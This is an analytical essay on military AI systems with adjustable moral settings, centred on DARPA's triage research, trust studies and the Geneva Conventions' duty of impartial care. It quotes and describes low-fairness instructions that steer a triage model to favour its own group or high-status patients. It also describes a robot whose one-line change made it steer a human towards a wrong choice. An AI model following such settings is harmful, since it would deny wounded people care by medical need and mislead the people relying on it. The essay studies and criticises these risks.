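# Adjustable ethical dispositions in military AI and the risks of misuse and drift

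## Adjustable ethical dispositions and how they can fail

Some AI systems for military use have moral tendencies that a person can adjust, such as how much weight the system puts on fairness between patients. The best documented examples come from battlefield medicine, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds the In the Moment programme to build triage software that can adopt a particular person's way of making decisions. Armed forces have long used similar controls, such as limits on the civilian deaths an air strike may risk and orders about when a gun crew may fire.

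Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave a triage system of this kind a case in which a car has hit a thief and the person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief has the worse injuries, and the system must pick whom to treat first. With no moral target, it picks the thief because of the injuries. With the target "high moral desert", which tells it to favour patients who deserve well, it picks the other person and cites that person's "moral merit". The two runs use the same patients and the same language model, and differ only in their instructions. The second run worked as its designers intended, but it leaves open what the system would do with a worse instruction and what would stop it.

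A system's *ethical disposition* is its standing tendency to weigh moral considerations in a certain way when it makes choices. The idea belongs to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from character. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) apply it to machines in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, where they tune the "character" of a robot in a simulated care home to suit the people it serves.

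An *attribute* is one measurable dimension of a disposition, scored from low to high. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, use six for triage:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules even where an exception looks sensible
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
- risk aversion, or preferring outcomes that vary less
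- continuing care, or staying with the patient already under treatment
- moral desert, or favouring patients who acted well
- utilitarianism, or seeking the best total result for the group

Fairness ignores past actions and moral desert rewards them, so a system with both set to "high" has contradictory orders in the case of the thief. A "low" setting can also be defensible. In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance crew has loaded an armed robber when it learns that the clerk the robber shot is inside the shop, in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one of them. High continuing care means driving off with the robber, while low continuing care means unloading the robber and taking the clerk, which many decent people would prefer.

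A *setting* is a value that a person has chosen for one of the system's attributes, thresholds or limits. A *moral profile* is the full list of a person's or a system's attribute values. An *alignable decision-maker* is an AI system designed to match whatever profile a user picks, and an *alignment score* measures how closely its decisions match those of a given person. An *outer limit* is a restriction on conduct that applies regardless of the settings. In triage, for example, military medics have a duty to treat the wounded by medical need, whichever side they fought on.

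### Where a setting sits

The simplest way to set an ethical disposition is through a written instruction to a language model. Hu and colleagues put a paragraph of plain English before each case. For high fairness, they told the model to give everyone's needs equal consideration. For low fairness, they told it to favour patients of high social status or from its own group, and added that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". Changing such a setting takes no technical skill, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Without instructions, Llama2-13B matched high and low targets about half the time each. With them, it matched high targets 79.6 per cent of the time and low targets 76.1 per cent of the time, while Falcon-7B barely responded to the instructions.

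A setting can also be a target value in a scoring rule. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, let the language model judge the possible answers but not choose between them. For each answer $r$ the model estimates a score $s_k(r)$ between 0 and 1 on every attribute $k$. The user supplies a target $t_k$ for each attribute, and the system returns the answer at the smallest distance

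$$d(r)=\sqrt{\sum_k \left(s_k(r)-t_k\right)^2}.$$

Suppose answer A scores 0.8 on care and 0.2 on respect for authority, while answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user who wants care at 1.0 and authority at 0.2 gets A, which is at a distance of 0.2 from that target, against 0.99 for B. A user who wants care at 0.2 and authority at 1.0 gets B, at 0.14 against 1.0 for A. The scores are the same in both cases, so the model can score the answers once and the formula can then choose between them for any target. Six attributes at seven levels each, as in one of Adams and colleagues' test sets, make 117,649 possible profiles. The formula treats all of them alike, with no term to exclude a profile that nobody ought to have, and it always returns the nearest answer, however far that answer is from the target.

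In other cases, the adjustable setting is a numerical threshold. Fortune (2024), relaying accounts from Israeli intelligence sources, described a system named Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The Israeli army disputes this and, in a statement quoted by The Conversation, called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. With such a score, someone still has to choose the number above which a person counts as a target, and can later change that threshold without changing the scoring software.

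Last, a setting may be written into orders or a contract. In the American air war against Islamic State, commanders worked with a *casualty limit*, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is ruled out. Defense Daily reports that a strike commander who expected to exceed the limit had to seek approval from higher up, in some cases from the president. The Strategy Bridge, a journal on military strategy, proposes similar orders for armed robots, modelled on those for air defence. "Weapons hold" permits firing only when fired upon, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as enemy, and "weapons free" at anything not identified as friendly. Contracts can set similar limits between a supplier and a ministry. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, defended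 excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from the Pentagon's use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use". Because written limits bind people, they hold only as long as those people follow them or somebody checks.

### Who might change it

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), an early proposal for self-driving cars, has the passenger choose the moral approach the car will take in an unavoidable crash and the manufacturer ensure that the car follows it. In an army, people at several levels can make such adjustments. An operator can change a target, which in Ravichandran and colleagues' software means altering one argument through the user interface or the command line. A commander can move the thresholds for a whole theatre of war, and the ministry can rewrite the contract.

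Suppliers can also influence a model's dispositions, since they train it and may update it later. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. A foreign buyer of an adjustable system also acquires the means of adjusting it, and may want to set different values. Hu and colleagues and Ravichandran and colleagues publish their research code, so no purchase is needed to obtain it. Hu and colleagues warn that malevolent actors could use similar methods to align models to malicious ends.

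In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield ranks hacking as the most serious danger, because a few lines of code determine how a robot with explicit ethical rules behaves, and an attacker can find and alter them. Winfield also worries that users or support engineers will choose settings outside an "ethical envelope", by mistake or on purpose. To prevent this, he proposes having no user-adjustable ethics settings at all. That would remove the defining feature of an alignable decision-maker and, by his own account, would not keep hackers out.

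### Misuse, setting drift and behaviour drift

*Misuse* is a deliberate change of setting that produces conduct the law or the system's purpose forbids. An officer misuses the triage system by loading the low-fairness paragraph so that the unit's own lightly wounded are treated before dying prisoners. The system's alignment score would not reveal this, because it measures how well decisions match the target, even when the target is bad. Hu and colleagues' best configuration, which also sampled the model several times, matched low targets about as often as high ones, averaging 86.4 per cent for low targets and 83.0 per cent for high targets across the six attributes.

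*Setting drift* is a gradual change in the settings, and superiors may have authorised every step. Military Times (2016), citing six anonymous defence officials, reported such a change in the war against Islamic State. Strikes that risked civilian deaths had been confined to very limited cases. From autumn 2015, several targeting areas allowed strikes that risked up to ten civilian deaths, and the general running the war could approve strikes that had previously needed approval from his headquarters, US Central Command. Nobody broke a rule by making these changes. It is also hard to choose a baseline for measuring the drift, since the limit for some targets had been as high as 26 in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010.

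*Behaviour drift* is a change in conduct while the settings stay the same. One cause is a change of the underlying model. Ravichandran and colleagues gave four language models the same fairness instructions, and the share of decisions that matched those instructions ranged from 58.3 per cent for the weakest model to 83.3 per cent for the strongest. An army that swapped one of these models for another would still see "high fairness" on the screen. This evidence is thin because the dataset has only six fairness scenarios. If each counts once at high fairness and once at low, the gap is three answers out of twelve. The study also compares different models, whereas the worrying case is a single fielded system that changes over time.

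The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A password can keep unauthorised people from changing the settings, but it does nothing about a general who is authorised to change them. A log of past settings would reveal the general's changes, but it would not show that a new model behaves differently under the same settings. Only repeated tests of the system's behaviour can detect that.

### Copying trusted people or applying stated principles

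The dials exist because of a choice about where a military machine should get its values. The In the Moment programme copies people whom others already trust. It starts from the premise that seasoned leaders disagree about hard cases, so there is no agreed set of right answers against which to mark a machine, as Matt Turek, then the programme manager, explained in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Turek borrowed a way round this from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If it falls within that range, they call the program comparable to a human.

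If trusted people differ, a machine that is to match each of them needs an adjustable setting for every dimension on which they differ, and each setting must be able to be raised or lowered. Turek also rejected fixed values because "commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario". DARPA has a practical motive too. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the hypothesis that a person will more readily hand difficult decisions to an AI that can be aligned. Whether it matters that a machine reflects trustworthy people's morals is still a research question for the agency, and *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) lists it among the programme's fundamental ones.

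The dial lacks the outer limit that the imaging method has. In the imaging method, a program fails if it draws outside the range of expert outlines. Adams and colleagues' distance rule accepts any target between 0 and 1, whether or not a trusted person ever held it. A designer could restore the limit by admitting only targets within the range held by vetted people, but the formula does not require it.

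The other approach is to write the values down first. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, a separate programme, develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it within "military operational values". By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts for the work (DARPA, 2024). Stated principles give an examiner a standard to test a machine against, but they do not make the machine tamper-proof. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots. One played a human trying to pick the correct one of two buttons. The other knew the answer, predicted the outcome of each of its five possible actions, and took the action with the highest value $q$. Three versions of this second robot differed by a single line of code, which defined $q$. With $q = q_{\text{human}}$, the value of the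 outcome for the human, it pointed out mistakes and otherwise kept still. With $q = q_{\text{robot}}$, it went for the correct button itself and ignored the human. With $q = -q_{\text{human}}$, it steered the human towards the wrong button.

Both kinds of machine can therefore be made to act unethically. Editing the ethical robot's one line of code is sabotage, which an inspector could in principle detect by comparing the code with the original, whereas giving an alignable decision-maker a new target is ordinary use. However, written principles often leave hard cases open. For example, a rule to treat the more seriously injured first doesn't settle whether to treat the robber or the clerk. The two approaches can also be combined, with principles setting the outer limits and human examples guiding the choices within them.

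### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

The most obvious outer limits on the use of force are already law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) sets out three basic rules on the conduct of hostilities. These rules are written into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and are also customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. States must also review new weapons for legality.

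*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guides to international humanitarian law, notes that the rule binds every state as customary law. Changing an AI system's threshold does not make a civilian a lawful target.

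*Proportionality* forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no number, so a casualty limit cannot replace it. A strike that commanders expect to kill four civilians falls within a limit of ten but is still unlawful if the target has very little military value.

The rule of *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack that would clearly be excessive. Using a setting that skips a feasible check to save time would breach this duty even if the target turned out to be military.

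## DARPA's triage AI that can be set to one person's values

The three rules above govern attacks, so they don't cover triage decisions, such as which of two wounded people a medic should treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme is about these decisions. In the programme's opening solicitation, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could decide "human-off-the-loop", meaning with nobody approving or supervising each choice. It ruled out any approach that would need a person to help make the difficult decisions, in testing or in use. Matt Turek later said in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that he expected the work to support both full automation and systems that a human could override.

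Trusted people disagree about the decisions this programme deals with, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the software and approve it on that basis. DARPA relies instead on the idea that someone who already trusts a particular medic should have some trust in a machine that decides as that medic does.

DARPA had two uses in mind. In the first, a small unit with little medical training would use a machine modelled on a group of carefully chosen triage experts. In the second, the senior officer running a combat support hospital would use a machine tuned to that officer's own way of deciding, since the officer would probably be held responsible for what it does. The schedule allowed 24 months to match the largest cluster within a group of experts, then 18 more to match a single person.

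DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and barred the evaluator from working on the two areas it would evaluate. Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology (SoarTech) were to measure people's decision-making. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research were to build the alignable decision-makers. Kitware (2023) put the value of its contract at $11.5 million. CACI International was the evaluator. The fourth area, policy and practice, went to a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied advisers on ethical, legal and social questions.

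### Which attributes count

Hu and colleagues drew their six triage attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios to test them, with the number per attribute ranging from three for protocol focus to 21 for utilitarianism. They made each answer's label obvious to a human reader so that the dataset would test whether a model follows a target, rather than whether it can guess what an answer implies.

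The evaluation team later worked with a different set. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four attributes:

- merit focus, or ranking patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or ranking patients by how closely they are associated with the medic's own unit
- personal safety, or putting one's own safety first when triage becomes dangerous
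- search or stay, or going to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found

Merit focus is close to the older moral desert, while affiliation focus covers part of what Hu and colleagues counted as a lack of fairness. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes. In *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a smaller research call in support of the programme, the agency says it wants attributes that generalise and are "predictive of trust". This is a psychological criterion, so affiliation focus can meet it if medics differ in how much they favour their own unit and trust others who favour it to the same degree, regardless of whether they ought to favour it at all.

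### Measuring a person

Setting a machine to a person's values requires first turning those values into numbers. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes SoarTech's method. The person fills in psychological questionnaires and then answers a series of *probes*, each a hard choice in a triage story. A typical probe presents two casualties and five courses of action, and tests "volume of life", the weight a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. Someone high on this attribute would rather treat several moderately injured patients than one who is close to death, while someone low on it would go to the worst injured even if fewer survived overall.

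Each answer receives a score on the attribute. SoarTech places a small smooth bump over each score and adds the bumps together, instead of averaging the scores. The resulting curve shows both the person's typical scores and how much they vary. The team had first tried using a single number instead of a curve, but alignment scores then bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machines built to match their target perfectly.

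The machine answers the same probes and gets its own curve. To compare the person's curve $P$ with the machine's curve $Q$, SoarTech uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D$ measures how poorly the average curve $M$ stands in for each of the two. Identical curves give zero, and the figure rises as they separate. Kitware (2025) used a simpler alignment score for its own tests, one minus the gap between the machine's average value and the target. A machine that averages 0.6 against a target of 0.8 therefore scores 0.8. On this measure the tuned system did 31 per cent better on average than the same kind of system with no target.

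The measurements are based on few answers. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but their first trust experiment had about 12 per attribute and the next had six. To compensate, they had a larger group answer both simple trade-off questions and full scenarios. This showed them how people with a given attribute value tend to respond, and they interpreted each new person's few answers using that pattern. This is a sensible fix, but the resulting profile is partly a guess based on other people's answers, and the machine will apply it to every patient.

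SoarTech also assumes that the attributes are stable traits. A medic who scores high on "volume of life" may turn to the most critical patients once enough others are safe, and SoarTech would attribute this to changed circumstances rather than changed values. DARPA, however, allowed in its solicitation that a person's attributes may vary between scenarios. The programme has some evidence that answers given at a desk carry over to other settings. McVay and colleagues found that they predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

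### Setting the machine

Kitware's ALIGN software applies a profile in the simplest way, through a written instruction. The user chooses a scenario, a language model and a target such as high moral desert, and the software loads the matching instruction. The model must then give its reasons before its choice, in a fixed format that the program can read. By default, Ravichandran and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable next word, so that the same case gives the same answer each time. In the case of the thief and the bystander who tried to stop the theft, the moral desert instruction alone reverses the order of treatment.

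When given no target, the models in the triage tests scored almost 50 per cent, because a model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low is right half the time. With instructions, the four general-purpose models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent. The larger version of Kaleido, a specialised model that estimates whether an answer supports or opposes a given value, averaged 83 per cent but scored only 50 per cent on fairness, no better than chance. An army that compared only the averages would choose Kaleido without seeing that its fairness setting did not work.

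Hu and colleagues refined the method with a weighted vote. They ran the model five times with the instruction for the wanted value and five times with the instruction for its opposite. An answer gained a vote each time the model chose it under the first instruction and lost one each time the model chose it under the second. For example, say the target is high moral desert and the model strongly favours the thief, who has the worse injuries. Under the high instruction, it picks the bystander twice and the thief three times. Under the low instruction, it picks the thief all five times. A simple majority of the first five runs would put the thief first. The weighted vote gives the bystander $2-0=2$ and the thief $3-5=-2$, so the bystander is treated first. Subtracting the opposite runs removes most of the model's own preference and leaves the effect of the instruction. For a user who wants low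 moral desert, the same ten runs can be used with the signs reversed.

In the third method, a program makes the choice instead of the model. For each attribute in the target, the model receives a definition and five worked examples resembling the case, then scores all the options side by side. Adams and colleagues can average the scores from five such rounds to make them more stable. The program then picks the option whose scores have the smallest Euclidean distance from the target, using the formula given earlier.

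Suppose that the thief belongs to the medic's own unit and that the user has set merit focus and affiliation focus. Treating the bystander scores 0.9 on merit and 0 on affiliation, and treating the thief scores 0.1 and 1. For a medic with merit at 0.8 and affiliation at 0.3, the distances are

$$d_{\text{bystander}}=\sqrt{(0.9-0.8)^2+(0-0.3)^2}\approx 0.32,\qquad d_{\text{thief}}=\sqrt{(0.1-0.8)^2+(1-0.3)^2}\approx 0.99,$$

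and the bystander goes first. For a medic with merit at 0.6 and affiliation at 0.9, the bystander is at 0.95 and the thief at 0.51, so the thief goes first.

Neither calculation includes the injuries. The solicitation had asked for algorithms that balance the facts of the situation against the preferred attributes, but this formula counts medical need only if someone makes it one of the attributes. Otherwise, it can affect the result only indirectly, through the model's scoring. The method does produce a record, so an inspector can read the scores, see which attribute decided the case and dispute it. That is much harder when a model outputs only a choice.

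### Do medics trust a machine that decides as they would?

The programme defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm (Turek, 2024). Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust".

In an early study, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics the choices of anonymous decision-makers and asked how far they trusted each one. Alignment had no significant link with trust, either for volume of life or for "quality of life", the weight a medic gives to how well patients will function afterwards. The team blamed sparse probes and unclear scenarios. In the next study, they added a severity score for each casualty, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, though not reliably for quality of life. When they rescored the same answers with their calibration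 method, the link appeared for both attributes. The quality-of-life result still needs to be confirmed in a fresh sample because it depended on the change of scoring.

McVay and colleagues tested, with other attributes, whether people trust a machine more when it is aligned with them. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each participant first answered probe questions. The team then picked the available target most like that person's profile and the one least like it. Participants saw decisions from three machines, one set to each target and one with no target, and rated their trust in each. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the machines followed a single attribute and 0.23 when they followed several. When participants had to choose between the matching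 machine and the one with no target, they chose the matching machine 85 per cent of the time.

The two results are closer than they look. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, so a medic's trust in a machine depends mostly on other factors. But some people rate generously and others harshly, which weakens the correlation without affecting a straight choice between two machines. The study met DARPA's goals for preference but not for trust. The agency wanted medics to prefer the tuned machine 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second, and they reached the higher figure. For its measure of the link between alignment and trust, a slightly different statistic from the study's, it wanted 0.3 and then 0.5, and the study fell short of both.

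The forced choice behind the 85 per cent figure also cannot separate the benefit of matching a particular medic from the benefit of matching medics in general. McVay and colleagues report that the difference between tuned and untuned machines was larger than the variation among the human participants. If the untuned model was odd by human standards, a machine set to the average medic might have beaten it too. The correlations, though small, are better evidence for personal tuning because they include machines set to the profile least like the participant's own. The forced choice also gave participants no option to keep the decision themselves, so it shows which machine they preferred but not whether they would hand a real patient to either.

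Britain repeated the exercise in October 2025, when the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's tools at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl described them in March 2026 in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The attributes were merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants went through simulated mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and then in virtual reality. Afterwards they reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who either shared their priorities or did not, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only at the end that the medic was an AI. Dstl published no figures with its account, so the trials do not yet strengthen or weaken the American result.

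DARPA had planned mass-casualty triage for the programme's second phase, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity, where the trade-offs are among keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Kitware has added a step that estimates how relevant each attribute is to the case at hand. The goal is still for people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions.

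### The case for tuning

Much of the case for these machines starts from disagreement among experts. Two trauma surgeons with the same training and the same patients may disagree about whether to use the last units of blood on one dying soldier or save them for casualties who haven't arrived yet, without either being wrong. A machine with one fixed answer would apply the view of whoever wrote its software across a whole army.

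A language model that has not been tuned to anyone's values still chooses a patient, and in the thief's case it chose by severity of injuries. That is a defensible value, but no medic or commander had selected it. Defenders of tuning can fairly say that a disposition is easier to challenge when someone has measured it and written it down than when it came unnoticed from the training data.

DARPA says that the makers of self-driving cars fix the car's attitude to risk in advance, and that drivers have no independent way to compare it with their own. It argues that this may be acceptable on roads, where the rules barely change from day to day, but not in operations where a commander's intent can shift within a single episode. In Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*, Alice Leung, who leads the work at Raytheon BBN, calls it unlikely that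 a "one-size fits all trusted AI model exists". Leung wants to suit the AI to its user by adjusting traits such as risk tolerance or willingness to change plans.

Responsibility is another reason to set the AI to the values of the person in charge. If the head of a field hospital must answer for the machine's choices, it seems unfair for those to be choices they would never have made.

Finally, the system can save lives only if medics are willing to use it. Dstl expects that medics who are more confident in delegating would triage and treat larger groups faster, and that an experienced medic's principles would guide less experienced ones. After an attack that leaves two medics with forty casualties, these gains could matter more than any small difference between moral profiles. The argument depends on people delegating more readily to a machine that decides as they would, and the trust studies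 offer modest support for this.

### Trust and being right

Those studies measure how much a machine resembles its user. A medic who strongly favours the unit's own wounded might have an affiliation focus of 0.9. A machine that averages 0.9 would get a perfect alignment score on Kitware's measure, and the study's correlation predicts that this medic will trust it more than the alternatives. A second medic, at 0.1, will tend to trust it least. The ratings differ because the users differ, while the machine and the patients stay the same, so a high rating does not show whether the machine treats patients well. The ratings also leave out the patients themselves, including any prisoner placed last in the queue.

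An experiment funded by the same programme found that the effect also appears in people without medical expertise. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, recruited online. Each participant made a choice and then saw a synthetic decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. In the main analysis, a matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The simple correlation between matching and trust was 0.15 for participants recruited through Reddit and 0.22 for those from Amazon's task marketplace. The second figure equals the one for military medics, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies scored alignment differently. The civilians' greater trust in decision-makers that agreed with them cannot have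 come from professional judgement about good care. Smith and colleagues warn that relying on AI too much or too little can have serious consequences.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (2026)* distinguishes first-order decisions, such as which path to take at a fork, from second-order decisions about how to make that choice: by a rule, by habit, or by leaving it to someone else. Calibrating trust belongs to the second level and means judging whether the delegate deserves the delegation. DARPA's experiments record whether people would delegate. To learn whether the machine deserved it, researchers would also need a judgement of the treatment decisions that does not depend on who the user is.

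The programme chose these decisions because they have no right answer, but that doesn't mean no such judgement exists. Several answers can be acceptable while others are plainly wrong. In DARPA's own comparison, radiologists outline the same organ differently but would all reject an outline drawn around the wrong organ. Affiliation focus shows where the line between acceptable and wrong answers might fall. Dstl describes it as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, where it only breaks ties. But at a high enough value in the distance formula, it can put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a dying stranger.

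### Vetted experts and the missing limit

DARPA has a better answer, that the targets are supposed to come from people who deserve to be copied. If the reference person is a good medic, likeness to that person is evidence of good decisions, and the alignment score serves the purpose Turek intends. The solicitation calls for a reference pool of people "already trusted to make critical decisions" in the relevant field. This is a real safeguard for the small unit with a machine modelled on chosen experts, because the soldiers using it would not be supplying the values.

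The safeguard protects the other intended use much less. The hospital's senior officer is both the user and the person whose values the AI is set to, and qualifies by training and rank. DARPA assumes that such a person belongs to the trusted group or resembles it, but its technical requirements include no check on this. The group may also be as small as three to five people, too few to show where the acceptable range ends. McVay and colleagues did not test the safeguard in their trust study. They wanted to know whether similarity produces trust, so they matched machines to the participants' own profiles, and any profile would serve that purpose.

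Several requirements in DARPA's solicitation come close to limiting how a machine's attributes can be set, but none of them forbids any particular value. A machine whose attributes are far from those of the reference pool gets a low alignment score, but that does not stop anyone from using it. A machine tuned to one unusual person, and scored against that person, would get a high score. Evaluators must also define a region of attribute values and check that the tuned machine falls inside it. This tests how accurately the builders can steer the machine, and the region changes when the target does. The machines receive defence policy and rules of engagement as background documents, but no instruction that these override the target when the two conflict.

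The policy team's duties include ethical guidance throughout the programme and a "certification model" for triage machines, which should set out what an approving authority should consider and how to assess it. Such a model could bar certain targets, for instance by capping affiliation focus at a level where it can never outweigh a difference in injuries. DARPA did not ask for such a cap, and it required a draft of the model by the end of the second phase.

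## Lowering fairness in battlefield triage and the limit set by the Geneva Conventions

A cap of this kind matters most for fairness, because the research software includes written instructions for treating patients unfairly. The low-fairness instruction that Hu and colleagues wrote directs the triage model to favour its own group, people of high status, people it has a good relationship with and people hurt "while being virtuous or innocent". It also directs the model to consider putting first the patients it views as "more significant or useful". A language model has no group or relationships of its own, so it must infer from the scenario whose to favour, presumably the medic's. The instruction also calls for answers "deeply grounded in medical knowledge", so a supervisor who reads the output could find accurate remarks about blood loss next to a choice that depended on rank.

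Hu and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions, a high and a low one for each of their six attributes. Two of the others also lead the model away from medical grounds. High moral desert allows it to withhold resources from people hurt while doing wrong or through their own neglect, and low utilitarianism allows it to decide by "personal feelings towards patients". But low moral desert points the model towards medical urgency, so a rule against all low settings would remove some of the safest ones.

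### Why the software has a low-fairness setting

The experiment needed both ends of every scale because a model that always chose the fair answer would score perfectly on a high-fairness target even if the instruction had no effect. Only a low-fairness target would show whether the instruction changed the model's answers.

The weighted vote subtracts the choices made under the opposite instruction, so even an army that wanted only fair triage would have to keep the low-fairness paragraph in its software. Anyone who could edit the configuration could then make low fairness the target.

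Removing the paragraph would reduce accuracy fairly little for users who want high settings. With Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, Hu and colleagues compared the full vote with one that used only the five runs under the wanted instruction. Without the opposite runs, accuracy across the six attributes fell from 83.0 to 79.5 per cent on high targets and from 86.4 to 75.8 per cent on low ones. The loss on high targets is smaller than the standard error of either figure, about four points. Most of the benefit of the opposite runs went to users who wanted low settings.

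### How well low settings work

These models are now long out of date, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The 2024 results below are for the two best models with the weighted vote, averaged over all six attributes.

| Model | Accuracy on high targets | Accuracy on low targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.5% | 84.9% |

The standard errors are about four to six points, so the low targets' lead may be due to chance. But Hu and colleagues found that the vote improved low targets more than high ones in every model they tried. They suspect that the models' untuned behavior was closer to the high ends, leaving the low ends more room to improve. Either way, small models that anyone could download were already about as easy to steer toward low targets as toward high ones.

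The evidence on fairness itself is much weaker, since only six of the 62 scenarios test it. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues call fairness the hardest attribute to set, but in the main text they name utilitarianism and risk aversion as the hardest. They also warn there that results for attributes with few scenarios, including fairness, may be less reliable.

Among the newer models that Ravichandran and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 32B matched the fairness target 66.7 per cent of the time and Mistral 7B 75.0 per cent, between the weakest model's 58.3 per cent and the strongest's 83.3 per cent. Each figure combines instructions to be fair with instructions to be unfair, so a buyer cannot tell from it how reliably a model follows each kind. Mistral's 75.0 per cent could mean that it followed every instruction to be fair and half of those to be unfair, or the reverse.

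Later work made low settings more effective and their wording more respectable. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), funded by the same DARPA programme, enlarged the test set to 200 scenarios and rewrote the instructions. Its low-fairness text still favours the machine's own group and people of high status, but it drops the word "prejudices" and describes this way of choosing as serving the "broader strategic and moral objectives of the military medical system". The instructed conduct is much the same, but a reviewer skimming a list of settings would be less likely to object.

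OpenAI's GPT-4o matched high targets 88 per cent of the time and low targets 22 per cent when Chen and colleagues gave it only the target's name. Step-by-step reasoning with a full description of the target raised accuracy on low targets to 47 per cent, and the new method raised it to 68 per cent. In this method, the model lists the facts about each patient and weights each fact by its relevance to the target. The method then drops facts weighted below 0.3 and adds up the rest. Without the dropping step, accuracy on low targets was 30.5 per cent. If the target is low fairness, the dropped facts could include how badly a patient is hurt.

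Chen and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy at the high and low ends of an attribute a bias, and count its reduction from 66 points to 22.5 as an improvement. That makes sense for an attribute such as risk aversion, where neither end is wrong. But a model that keeps choosing the fair answer when asked for the unfair one gives patients some protection, and closing the gap removes it. The figures combine all six attributes, so they don't show how much of that protection GPT-4o had or lost.

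All three teams warn about misuse. Hu and colleagues leave preventing malicious uses to further research. Ravichandran and colleagues worry about stereotypes that a language model picks up in training, and they write that users can "mitigate or exacerbate" these risks because the software makes it easy to swap models. Chen and colleagues fear that better reasoning could make harmful or deceptive systems more credible, and they ask for human oversight. These warnings are rather general. None of the teams proposes barring a target, and none discusses the most obvious case, in which an authorised user picks low fairness from the settings the researchers supplied.

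### What the Geneva Conventions require

Most of the low-fairness instruction conflicts with Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on land and binds every state. The article requires care without "adverse distinction" based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and says "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one patient before another. The 1929 version ruled out only distinctions of nationality, and the drafters added the other criteria after the Second World War. Because the ban covers only adverse distinctions, it allows extra help, such as warmer quarters for wounded prisoners used to a tropical climate.

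In *Caring for Compatriots* (2015), an essay on military medical ethics, Michael Gross calls this the "iron rule" of medical treatment in war. He also quotes the official commentary on the article, under which each side must treat fallen enemies as it would its own wounded. The ICRC takes the same position in its casebook, allowing priority for medical reasons but not for nationality. The duty applies to soldiers as well as doctors, and it protects the wounded in their own army's care as well as prisoners.

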